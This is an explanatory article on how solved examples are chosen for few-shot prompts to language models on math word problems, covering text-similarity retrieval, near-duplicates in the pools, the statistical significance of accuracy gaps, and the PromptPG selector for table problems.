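# Choosing in-context examples for math word problems: text similarity, relevance and language-model accuracy

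## How a few-shot prompt for a word problem is built and scored

A math word problem is a short text that describes a situation with some quantities and asks for a missing one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation of Intelligence*, trace work on solving these problems by machine from the 1960s, through handwritten rules and small purpose-built neural networks, to large language models, which are networks that predict how a text continues. A language model usually solves more word problems when the prompt includes a few solved ones before the question, a technique called in-context learning. Accuracy depends on which solved problems are used, and there are several competing ways to pick them.

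The text that the model receives is its prompt. A complete prompt with two solved problems looks like this:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstration 1 | Problem: A baker has 24 rolls and sells 9 of them before noon. How many rolls are left? Solution: The baker started with 24 rolls and sold 9. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. |
| Demonstration 2 | Problem: A bus has 11 rows with 4 seats in each row. How many seats does the bus have? Solution: There are 11 rows of 4 seats. 11 × 4 = 44. The answer is 44. |
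| Query | Problem: Nadia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. How many pencils does she keep? Solution: |

The query is the problem the model has to solve. The solved problems above it are demonstrations, which many papers call exemplars or in-context examples, and they are chosen from a collection called the pool. The working between each problem and its final number is a chain of thought. The model continues the text from the end of the prompt, and a good continuation here would be "3 × 12 = 36 pencils. 36 − 7 = 29. The answer is 29." A prompt with a handful of demonstrations is few-shot, one with none is zero-shot, and one with dozens or hundreds is many-shot.

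In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight demonstrations by hand and put the same eight before every query whose answer was a number rather than a multiple-choice option. Google's model PaLM 540B solved 17.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test set, when the demonstrations gave only final answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the working.

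The prompt does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the prompt as a sequence q₁ a₁ … q_k a_k q\*, where each pair (q_i, a_i) is a demonstration from the pool and q\* is the query. A selection method tries to find the k pairs that make the correct answer to q\* most probable. Some methods train a small selector to do this, but the large model that answers stays frozen. Two methods can therefore be compared using the same model, test questions and prompt layout, with only the chosen pairs differing. The results are harder to interpret if the number of demonstrations or the way the model samples its answers also changes.

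### The test sets

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Federated Prompting and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Improving LLMs Answering* (2023) reports 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. The training problems come with written solutions, so they are a natural pool of demonstrations, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) still takes most of its demonstrations from them. The problem writers avoided reusing one sentence pattern with new numbers, so the pool should seldom contain a near-duplicate of a GSM8K query, meaning a problem that differs only in names or numbers. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that breaks them.

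MultiArith has 600 problems, each needing two or more operations. SVAMP has 1,000 short problems that need at most two. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, made SVAMP from 100 seed problems by changing the question, adding or altering information, or reordering the text. Most of the arithmetic sets that Wei and colleagues used have only test problems, so the demonstrations must come from elsewhere.

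AQuA consists of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions, at the level of graduate admission tests. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), which introduced it, sets aside 250 problems for testing (Wei and colleagues scored 254). Unlike GSM8K's pool, AQuA's consists largely of variations on existing problems. About 34,000 problems came from existing collections, and crowd workers wrote another 70,000 modeled on those, sometimes changing little more than the values. The AQuA team removed copies of test problems from the training set by hand. *MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) annotates 37,200 AQuA problems with the sequence of operations that solves each one, and sets aside 8% of them, a little under 3,000, for testing. It also reports that crowd workers did not always update the solution when they changed a problem, which left some of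 AQuA's solutions wrong. A selection method that draws on AQuA can therefore retrieve a near-copy of the query with a wrong solution.

Math23K is a set of about 23,000 elementary problems in Chinese. MATH is much harder than the others. Its 12,500 problems come from American school competitions (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*), with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and many are not word problems in the everyday sense. All of these sets are plain text, unlike TabMWP, where the solver also has to read a table.

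### Similar wording and shared method

A solved problem may help with a query because of its text similarity or its relevance. Two problems have high text similarity if they read alike. The usual way to measure this is to pass both texts through an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts close in meaning get nearby lists. The cosine between two lists u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), is close to 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Cruder measures count shared words. A demonstration is relevant if its solution uses the method that the query needs. The following query and two candidate demonstrations illustrate the difference.

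| | Problem | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | Mara has 30 books and puts 5 on each shelf. How many shelves does she fill? | 30 ÷ 5 = 6 |
| Candidate about books | Mara has 30 books on a shelf and puts 5 more on it. How many books are on the shelf? | 30 + 5 = 35 |
| Candidate about water | A gardener pours 84 litres of water into cans that hold 7 litres each. How many cans does he fill? | 84 ÷ 7 = 12 |

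The candidate about books has the same name, objects and two numbers as the query, so almost any embedding model would rank it first. But its solution uses addition, and the query needs division. The candidate about water shares almost no nouns with the query but is solved the same way.

An equation template is one way to define "the same way" precisely. Patel and colleagues write the operator first and replace every number with a placeholder, so the query and the water problem both become "÷ n n" and the other book problem becomes "+ n n". Templates are a rough guide, since 4 × (3 + 5) and 4 × 3 + 4 × 5 have different templates but may solve the same problem. A more basic difficulty is that the query's wording is given, but the model has yet to find its method. Luo and colleagues observe that most selection methods use similarity of language and few use similarity of structure, often because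 the structure is hard to extract.

How much text similarity and relevance differ depends on the collection. Patel and colleagues trained solvers on ordinary word problems, then tested them on problems with the question deleted and only the story left. On MAWPS, the English collection that includes MultiArith, the best solver still got 77.7% right, compared with 88.7% with the question in place. In a collection like that, the story is largely enough to determine the operation, so a problem with similar wording will often be relevant too. SVAMP is designed to break this link. In one of its sample problems, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The answer is 8 − 3 if the question asks how many pens Jack has now, and 5 + 3 if it asks about Mary. On SVAMP, the same kind of solver got 30.8% right without the questions and only 43.8% with them.

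### Scoring an answer

Accuracy is the share of queries for which the model's final answer matches the stored one. Both demonstrations in the prompt above end with "The answer is" and a number. The model tends to imitate this format, so a short program can extract the number. For AQuA, the program looks for the letter of an option. Answers in MATH are harder to compare because they can be fractions or expressions. Its reference solutions put the final answer in a box, and the scoring program standardizes the contents of the boxes before comparing them, so that 0.5 equals 1/2 and a missing unit is not counted as an error. Faulty extraction rules have distorted some published results.

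Scoring only the final answer ignores the working. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right number on GSM8K, and found that one or two (the paper gives both figures) were correct by luck. In one of these, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go to eat. The model worked out that the second group has 12 penguins and gave 12 as the number left behind, which is correct. Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number but common on AQuA, where each question has five options. Blind guessing there would score about 20%, and PaLM 540B scored 25.2% when its demonstrations held only final answers.

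### How large chance differences are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test set as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error measures how much accuracy would vary from one draw to another. For answers scored as right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. With p = 0.6 and the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, this is √(0.24/1319) = 0.0135, or 1.35 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for a measured accuracy of 60% it runs from about 57.4% to 62.6%.

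Comparing two methods adds the uncertainty of both. If each has a standard error of 1.35 points, the unpaired standard error of the gap between them is √(1.35² + 1.35²), or about 1.9 points. Suppose two equally good methods each answered a separate draw of 1,319 questions. A gap of 2 points or more would turn up in about 29% of such comparisons, and one of 3 points or more in about 12%. Gaps of that size are weak evidence that one way of choosing demonstrations beats another. The smaller sets are worse:

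| Test questions | Standard error near 60%, in points | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level, unpaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA, 254 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| MultiArith, 600 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 800 of GSM8K's problems | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| SVAMP, 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K, 1,319 | 1.35 | 3.7 |
| MathQA, about 2,980 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| MATH, 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The row for 800 problems is included because some studies, such as *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), score only part of GSM8K to save money. The figure for SVAMP is probably too small, because the formula assumes independent questions and SVAMP's 1,000 questions were derived from 100 seed problems. Miller's correction for related groups of questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

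A paired comparison is more precise because it runs both methods on the same questions and compares the results on each one. Most of the variation in a test set comes from some problems being harder than others, and that part cancels when both methods face the same problem. Suppose method A solves 791 of the GSM8K problems (60%) and method B solves 831 (63%). They disagree on 264 problems, of which only B solves 152 and only A solves 112. Only those 264 help show which method is better. The standard error of the 3-point gap is now about 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 from the unpaired formula, and chance would produce a gap this large only a little more than 1% of the time. Pairing helps more when the two methods agree more on which problems are hard, and two prompts for one model should agree a good deal. Pairing requires the result on every question, so a reader with only two published accuracies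 cannot compute it.

Pairing does not remove every source of chance. A model that samples its words at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller calculates that about 970 questions are enough to detect a true 3-point gap four times out of five, assuming paired scores with a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers. With one random answer per question and difficulty spread evenly, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions, nearly three times the size of the GSM8K test set. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the number needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions, in which the smallest detectable difference between two models falls from 8 points with pairing alone to between 2 and 4 with averaging as well. Reported error bars often omit some of this randomness. According to *A Calibrated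 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small.

Selection methods are usually compared with random selection, but accuracy can vary widely from one random draw of demonstrations to another. Wei and colleagues drew three sets of eight demonstrations at random from GSM8K and tested each with LaMDA 137B. The three sets scored 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6% on GSM8K, and 53.9%, 60.9% and 54.2% on MAWPS. A selection method that beat the first set by 5 points on MAWPS would have lost to the second, so a random baseline needs to be averaged over several draws.

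## Retrieving the problems whose wording is nearest

Nearest-neighbour retrieval fills the prompt with the k pool problems whose text is most similar to the query. It needs no training and no knowledge of the query's solution, so it is a simple baseline for more elaborate methods, such as selectors that learn by trial and error on table problems or retrievers that compare the computation graphs of solutions. Each query gets its own demonstrations, whereas Wei and colleagues use the same eight for every query.

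### The procedure

1. An embedding model embeds every pool problem. This happens once, and the embeddings go into storage.
2. The same model embeds the query.
3. A program computes the cosine between the query's embedding q and each pool embedding p.
4. The program sorts the pool by cosine and keeps the k highest.
5. It writes those k problems into the prompt with their solutions, the closest one last, and puts the query after them.

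In the cosine formula, q·p / (|q||p|), q·p is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two embeddings, and the length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared entries. Some implementations use the straight-line distance between the embeddings instead. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(q, p), so both measures rank the pool in the same order.

Take the earlier query about Mara, who has 30 books and puts 5 on each shelf, and suppose that its embedding is (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The numbers here are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of them. The pool has four problems:

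| Pool problem | Operation | Embedding | Length | Cosine with the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mara has 30 books on a shelf and puts 5 more on it. How many books are on the shelf? | 30 + 5 | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | (8 + 0 + 6) / (3 × 5) = 0.93 |
| A library puts 48 books on shelves that hold 8 each. How many shelves does it need? | 48 ÷ 8 | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| A gardener pours 84 litres of water into cans that hold 7 litres each. How many cans does he fill? | 84 ÷ 7 | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | (2 − 2 + 4) / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |
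| A train travels at 60 km an hour for 3 hours. How far does it go? | 60 × 3 | (−2, 2, 1) | 3 | (−4 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 0 |

With k = 2, the prompt contains the library problem, then Mara's addition problem, then the query. The solution directly above the query adds 30 and 5, although the query requires division. The gardener's problem uses the right method but ranks third, so it is left out.

Little evidence supports the convention of putting the closest problem last. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, put the closest example first by default and tried the reverse on about 3,600 factual questions. Closest first scored 41.6% and closest last 42.8%, a gap of about one standard error for an unpaired comparison. Three random orders scored between 42.0% and 42.5%. On two other question sets, closest first did slightly better.

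### Retrieval by shared words

Text similarity does not require an embedding model. According to *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), the two most common scores for choosing demonstrations are the cosine and BM25, a formula from search engines that treats each text as an unordered bag of words. For a query q and a pool problem p, BM25 adds up one term for every query word t:

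score(q, p) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b|p|/L)).

Here f is the number of times t occurs in p, |p| is the length of p, and L is the average length in the pool. IDF(t), which gives rare words more weight, is log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of problems in the pool and n is the number that contain t. In a pool the size of GSM8K's training set, the weight is about zero for a word found in half of the problems and 5.0 for a word found in 50.

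The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length affect the score. With the usual k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a problem of average length contributes exactly its weight. If it occurs twice, it contributes 1.43 times its weight, and its contribution stays below 2.5 times its weight however often it occurs. In a problem twice the average length, a single occurrence contributes 0.69 times the weight.

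BM25 would probably also rank Mara's addition problem first. Both texts contain the name "Mara", which is probably rare in the pool and so gets a large weight, although it has nothing to do with the solution method. BM25 also treats "books" and "novels" as unrelated words, whereas an embedding model would place them close together.

*Dr.ICL* (Luo, Xu et al., 2023) compared BM25 with an embedding model called GTR, using PaLM 540B and an instruction-tuned version of it on five datasets, including GSM8K and AQuA. Both retrievers beat random selection on average across the datasets, with one demonstration and with several. PaLM scored 61.0% on GSM8K with several GTR-retrieved demonstrations. BM25 takes less memory and is faster to search than GTR.

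They also illustrate a weakness of both retrievers with a well-known puzzle about a barn of chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in all. A general-purpose retriever may return texts about those animals instead of a more helpful example, another problem with two unknowns and two linear equations.

A more recent test found no benefit from word overlap. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) used TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, to pick demonstrations whose solutions a model had written. TF-IDF and random selection both scored 84% on 50 AQuA questions, 92% on 100 from SVAMP and 90% on 100 from GSM8K. The samples are small, though, with a standard error of about 5 points on AQuA, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed.

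### The 2021 experiments with GPT-3

The paper by Liu and colleagues is the usual reference for nearest-neighbour retrieval, though it is now dated. GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and its prompt and answer together were limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Liu and colleagues started from the problem that GPT-3's accuracy varied with the demonstrations it was given. With five random draws of demonstrations, its accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews was 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%.

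They first tested 100 factual questions, using either the 10 closest or the 10 farthest training questions as demonstrations. Accuracy was 46% with the closest and 31% with the farthest. They then ran the full method, which they called KATE, on three kinds of task. The embedding model was either RoBERTa, a general-purpose network, or a version of RoBERTa trained further to judge whether two sentences match in meaning.

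| Task and score | Demonstrations | Random selection | Nearest, plain RoBERTa | Nearest, RoBERTa trained on sentence matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| Describing a table in a sentence (ToTTo), overlap with a reference text | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| WebQuestions, exact match | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
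| TriviaQA, exact match | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

None of these tasks is a math problem. The 13-point gain on Natural Questions also has an explanation that does not carry over to arithmetic, which is that a retrieved demonstration can supply the fact a question asks for. When asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, GPT-3 correctly answered Olympia when one of the retrieved demonstrations asked where the statue of Zeus at Olympia stood. With random demonstrations, it answered Athens.

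Some of the retrieved questions were nearly the same as the query. When Luo and colleagues, in *Dr.ICL*, repeated the retrieval on Natural Questions, the closest demonstration had the query's correct answer in 12% of cases, compared with 1% on GSM8K. They read 100 of the matching cases from Natural Questions and found that in most of them the two questions meant the same thing.

Copying answers from the nearest neighbours, without GPT-3, scored only 24.0% on Natural Questions, so GPT-3 improved on retrieval alone. Accuracy with the nearest examples rose as Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, while accuracy with random examples hardly changed. A larger pool is more likely to contain a question very close to any given query.

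### Near-duplicates in the pool

For word problems, too, the gain from retrieval depends mostly on what the pool contains. If the pool holds a near-duplicate of the query, the model can copy the steps of the stored solution and substitute the new numbers, without working out which operations the problem requires. This works for problems of any difficulty, as long as the stored solution is correct.

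Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, found such problems in MathQA. Some test questions differed from the retrieved ones only in changes like "8 apples plus 9 bananas" to "10 apples plus 5 bananas". They compared selection methods on 200 held-out questions from each dataset:

| Selection method | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
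| Random, the same eight for every query | 52.5 | 86.5 | 33.0 |
| The eight most typical problems of the dataset, the same for every query | 52.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| Nearest neighbours of each query | 56.0 | 88.0 | 69.5 |

Retrieval more than doubled accuracy on MathQA. The gains of 3.5 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MultiArith are small enough to be due to chance with 200 questions. Fu and colleagues note that retrieval also requires someone to supply a worked solution for every problem in the pool, over 10,000 in this case, while a fixed prompt needs eight.

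Jie and Lu (2023), in *Leveraging Training Data in Few-Shot Prompting for Numerical Reasoning*, had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, write the solutions as short Python programs. A computer can check such a program by running it and comparing the result with the stored answer. For each training problem, they sampled up to five programs and kept the first that produced the right number. If none did, they dropped the problem from the pool. For each test question, they then retrieved the eight most similar remaining problems and put them in the prompt with their programs. Codex wrote a program for the test question, and running it gave the answer.

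They compared this with three other prompts: eight problems drawn at random from the same pool, the eight least similar ones, and the fixed demonstrations of PAL, an earlier method that also has the model write programs.

| | GSM8K | SVAMP | MathQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training problems with a working program | 6,363 of 7,473 | 3,071 of 3,138 | 7,676 of 16,191 |
| Test questions | 1,319 | 1,000 | 1,605 |
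| Accuracy, fixed PAL demonstrations | 71.6 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| Accuracy, random from the pool | 74.4 | 78.1 | 34.0 |
| Accuracy, eight least similar | 73.5 | 78.2 | 34.1 |
| Accuracy, eight most similar | 76.6 | 80.3 | 61.7 |

The accuracies for similar and dissimilar problems come from OpenAI's embedding model. Retrieval beat random selection by 2.2 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on SVAMP and 27.7 on MathQA. The gaps on GSM8K and SVAMP are not significant in an unpaired comparison, which would require more than 3 points on either set. The choice of embedding model barely changed the results for the most similar problems. With SimCSE, one of the other two models, accuracy on GSM8K was 76.0% even when the examples were the eight least similar problems, compared with 76.4% for the eight most similar.

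Retrieval beat PAL by 5.0 points on GSM8K, but random draws from the same pool already gained 2.8 of those points, so more than half of the improvement came from using the pool at all. The full gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Jie and Lu report that retrieval did better on 10.3% of the questions and PAL on 5.5%, and the paired method gives a gap of 4.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1.

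They give two reasons for the large gain on MathQA. First, as Fu and colleagues had observed, test questions resemble training questions more closely in MathQA than in the other datasets. Second, MathQA covers physics, probability and geometry, so eight fixed demonstrations cannot cover the knowledge it needs. The second reason would hold even in a pool without near-duplicates, because a retrieved probability problem can prompt the model to use a relevant formula. Repeating the test without the near-duplicates would show how much each reason contributes. The near-duplicates probably account for most of the gain, since a jump from 34% to 62% is hard to get just from examples on the same topic.

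Similar wording can also help in smaller ways. One GSM8K query asks what percentage of a dance class took hip-hop. PAL's program left out the multiplication by 100 that turns a fraction into a percentage. Codex included that step when the prompt contained problems retrieved for the query, several of which were about dances and percentages. Such help concerns the form of the answer, so the retrieved problems need not share the query's solution method.

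### Similar wording with a different method

Without near-duplicates, close wording is a much weaker guide. In an example from Patel and colleagues, John delivers 3 letters to every house. One version has him visit 8 houses and asks how many letters he delivered, which takes 3 × 8. Another has him deliver 24 letters in all and asks how many houses he visited, which takes 24 ÷ 3. Any measure of text similarity will rate these two problems as close. A small solver they trained without access to word order multiplied in both cases, answering 72 to the second, because it had associated the word "every" with multiplication. A language model that imitates the solution of the most similar demonstration can make the same mistake.

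The most direct test on GSM8K is by Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*. They took GSM8K's training set as the pool, measured similarity with the embedding model BGE, and compared the nearest problems with random ones, drawn afresh for each question. Accuracy on the full test set was as follows, with the nearest problems first in each pair and the random ones second:

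| Demonstrations | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.55 / 32.45 | 67.78 / 69.29 | 35.33 / 35.86 |
| 2 | 33.59 / 32.52 | 68.99 / 73.62 | 36.24 / 38.06 |
| 4 | 33.51 / 33.97 | 71.65 / 73.09 | 38.13 / 39.73 |
| 6 | 34.65 / 34.04 | 68.84 / 71.65 | 36.62 / 37.30 |

Random selection did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and its average lead across all 12 was 1.3 points. Most of the individual gaps are within the range expected by chance, but the largest, 4.6 points for Llama 3 with two demonstrations, is outside it.

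Yan and colleagues attribute the losses to the model carrying details over from the demonstrations into its answers. In one case Llama 3 wrote that each jar held 160 quarters, a figure from the demonstration. They read 180 errors on questions that Llama 3 usually got right and found that it had carried over information in 17 of them. They estimate that some form of distraction by the demonstration caused about 60% of the errors, though they based that figure on close inspection of only a few dozen cases.

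They then looked for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The troublesome tokens were often numbers and mathematical symbols, which influenced the output directly before they had taken in much information from the surrounding text. Such tokens put a large share of their attention on themselves, so a program can find them and set their weight on the next output token to zero. This raised accuracy in most settings, and the average gain was about half a point larger with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones. That is consistent with similar problems being more distracting, but a difference of half a point is weak evidence.

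The same paper shows that changing a single demonstration can change which questions a model gets right while barely affecting its overall accuracy. Llama 3 answered the whole test set 45 times, each time with one randomly chosen demonstration. Its accuracy averaged 67.7%, with only 4 points between the best and worst runs. Yet it got just 146 questions right every time and 52 wrong every time. On the other 85% of the questions, the outcome varied between runs. Choosing a good demonstration for each question could therefore raise accuracy considerably, but choosing by similarity did not achieve this.

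This experiment and Jie and Lu's both drew on GSM8K's training set but found opposite effects. Codex gained 2.2 points from similar problems, while the three smaller models lost 1.3. Codex had 175 billion parameters and the others had 13 billion or fewer, so it may have been better at ignoring irrelevant details. It also wrote programs, so a computer did the arithmetic. On GSM8K, similar wording seems to change accuracy by only a couple of points, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the model.

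The evidence against choosing the most similar problems is stronger on harder mathematics. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the geometry and number theory problems from MATH. They compared prompts built from the training questions most similar to each query, the least similar questions, and a set chosen without retrieval. Averaged over the models, the most similar set did worse than one or both of the others. It consistently did best on a different task, sorting bank customers' messages into categories. Messages with similar wording usually belong in the same category, so a similar example usually has the same answer as the query.

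In one of their geometry examples, the query gives a right-angled triangle with legs of 60 and 80 and a perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side. The task is to find the length of one of the two pieces into which the perpendicular cuts that side. The answer, 64, follows from the Pythagorean theorem and the area, or from similar triangles. The retrieved problem also begins with a diagram of right-angled triangles and asks for a length. But its triangles have angles of 60 degrees, so it can be solved just by halving 24 and then halving 12, which doesn't help with the query. According to Chung and colleagues, models given such a demonstration tend to reuse its steps.

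Embedding models might do better if they could recognize the mathematics behind a problem's wording. *MathNet* (2026), a collection of 30,676 Olympiad problems from 47 countries, includes a test of this ability, in which the model must find problems mathematically equivalent to a given one.

### Retrieving from other tasks

All of these experiments drew demonstrations from the same dataset as the query, or from one much like it. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew them from a different task, which rules out near-duplicates. They used GSM8K and five tests of logical reasoning. In ProntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given statements. In LogicalDeduction, it must work out the order of a set of objects from a list of clues. AR-LSAT consists of analytical questions from the US law school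 admission test. They tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The three retrieval methods were cosine similarity between BGE embeddings, BM25, and TopK+ConE. TopK+ConE takes the query's nearest neighbours by embedding, forms small groups of them, and keeps the group that makes the query's text most predictable to the answering model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from zero-shot to embedding retrieval for the three Gemma 3 models.

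| Pool → queries | 4B | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter → LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| ProntoQA → LogicalDeduction | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| GSM8K → LogicalDeduction | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K → ProntoQA | −6.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K → AR-LSAT | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| ProntoQA → GSM8K | −1.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Solved word problems helped the largest model with ordering puzzles, but solved logic problems barely helped with word problems. On GSM8K queries, the 4B model scored 0.4 to 2.4 points below zero-shot with every retriever and pool. The 27B model's score changed by between −0.1 and +0.5 points. It had little room to improve because it already solved about 93% of GSM8K without demonstrations.

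BM25 and embeddings had nearly the same average accuracy across the five models in the statistical comparison, at 66.7% and 66.6%. But BM25 sometimes failed on small models. The 4B model's accuracy fell by 19.7 points when it received FOLIO problems that BM25 had picked for LogicalDeduction queries.

The study's baseline is zero-shot prompting, with no comparison to randomly chosen examples from the same pools. Any worked solution can show a model how to lay out its reasoning, so randomly chosen ProofWriter problems might have produced part of the 12-point gain. Liu and colleagues credit the gains to demonstrations whose chains of inference have a compatible shape. As evidence, they count the shapes among LogicalDeduction questions that the 27B model got wrong without demonstrations and right with them. They leave out the questions that stayed wrong, so the count cannot show that a matching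 shape made the difference.

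## Word problems with tables and selectors trained by trial and error

Retrieval by text similarity roughly doubled accuracy on MathQA and barely changed it on GSM8K, both of which are plain-text collections. A table problem keeps part of its information in rows and columns, which an embedding model receives as one long string of words and numbers. *Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-Structured Mathematical Reasoning* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard collection of such problems, TabMWP (Tabular Math Word Problems). It also introduced PromptPG, a selector that learns by trial and error which demonstrations lead GPT-3 to the right answer.

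### The problems and their tables

TabMWP has 38,431 problems, with 23,059 for training, 7,686 for development and 7,686 for testing. They come from IXL, a website with school exercises, and cover grades 1 to 8. About three quarters are free-text questions, whose answer is a number. The rest are multiple choice, with 2.88 options on average. Every problem has a table and a step-by-step solution. The average table has 12.9 cells and the largest has 54.

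Human experts removed problems that a solver could answer without the table or by just reading a cell. GPT-3 without demonstrations solved 59.5% of 1,000 development problems when it had the table, the question and any answer options. It solved 6.1% with only the table and 7.0% with only the question. Crowd workers solved 90.22% of the test set.

A language model needs the table as text, so Lu and colleagues put each row on its own line, separate the cells with a vertical bar, and write the title, if there is one, above the rows. In a table of bead prices, for example, the row for spherical beads becomes "spherical beads | $3.42 per kilogram".

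The question is how much Tracy spends on 5 kilograms of spherical beads, 4 of star-shaped beads and 3 of flower-shaped beads. The solver has to find the three relevant rows among the table's seven. The spherical beads cost 3.42 × 5 = 17.10 dollars, the star-shaped ones 1.95 × 4 = 7.80 and the flower-shaped ones 2.18 × 3 = 6.54. The total is 31.44 dollars.

Flattening a table into text removes most signs of its type. For example, "4 | 9" means 4 of one thing and 9 of another in a table of counts, but it means the number 49 in a stem-and-leaf plot, a school diagram that groups numbers by their leading digits. An embedding model can therefore treat a table of counts and a stem-and-leaf plot as similar if both are about children. Lu and colleagues expected this weakness, and noted that text similarity does not capture structural facts such as the number of cells.

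In one of their test problems, a table lists how many parents and children took part in each activity at a birthday party, including the row "Playing tag | 4 | 9". The question is how many more children than parents played tag, so the answer is 9 − 4 = 5. The nearest neighbours used as examples were a stem-and-leaf plot of children's weights and a problem about the price of pancake mix. GPT-3 followed the plot example, read 4 as a stem and 9 as a leaf, and answered 9.

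### PromptPG

PromptPG picks two demonstrations from 20 candidates, which a program draws at random from the training set. BERT, a text network that Google published in 2018, turns the query p and each candidate e into embeddings. BERT stays frozen, and one small linear layer with weights W and b transforms its output:

h(e) = W·BERT(e) + b and h(p) = W·BERT(p) + b.

The score of a candidate is the dot product h(e)·h(p), and a softmax turns the 20 scores into probabilities:

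π(e | p) = exp(h(e)·h(p)) / Σₑ′ exp(h(e′)·h(p)).

If W left the embeddings as they were and b were zero, the ranking would be close to ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval. Training changes W and b so that candidates which help with a problem score higher for it, whether or not the two read alike. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a batch of 20 problems from a set of 160 training problems.
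2. For each problem, it draws two candidates according to π.
3. GPT-3 receives the two candidates with their solutions, then the problem, and writes an answer.
4. The reward r is +1 if the answer matches the stored one and −1 if it does not.
5. The program adjusts W and b to reduce the sum of −r ln π(e | p) over the batch.

The aim is to maximize the expected reward, Σₑ π(e | p) r(e). GPT-3 was available only through an interface that returned text, so the program could not trace how a change in W would affect its answer. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, avoids the need to. Since ∇π = π ∇ln π, the gradient of the expected reward is Σₑ π(e | p) r(e) ∇ln π(e | p). This is itself an average over draws from π, and a batch of N problems estimates it:

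∇E[r] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ln π(eᵢ | pᵢ).

This formula uses only the reward and the selector's probabilities. Suppose all 20 candidates start with probability 0.05 and GPT-3 answers correctly after a certain candidate. The gradient then raises that candidate's score in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and lowers each other score in proportion to 0.05. After a wrong answer, the signs flip. The two demonstrations in a prompt share one reward, so a useless one gets credit whenever the other leads GPT-3 to the right answer.

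Training on 160 problems for at most 30 passes takes up to 4,800 calls to GPT-3. Accuracy peaked at about 160 training problems and then fell. Enlarging the candidate set also helped only up to a point, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of searching a larger space.

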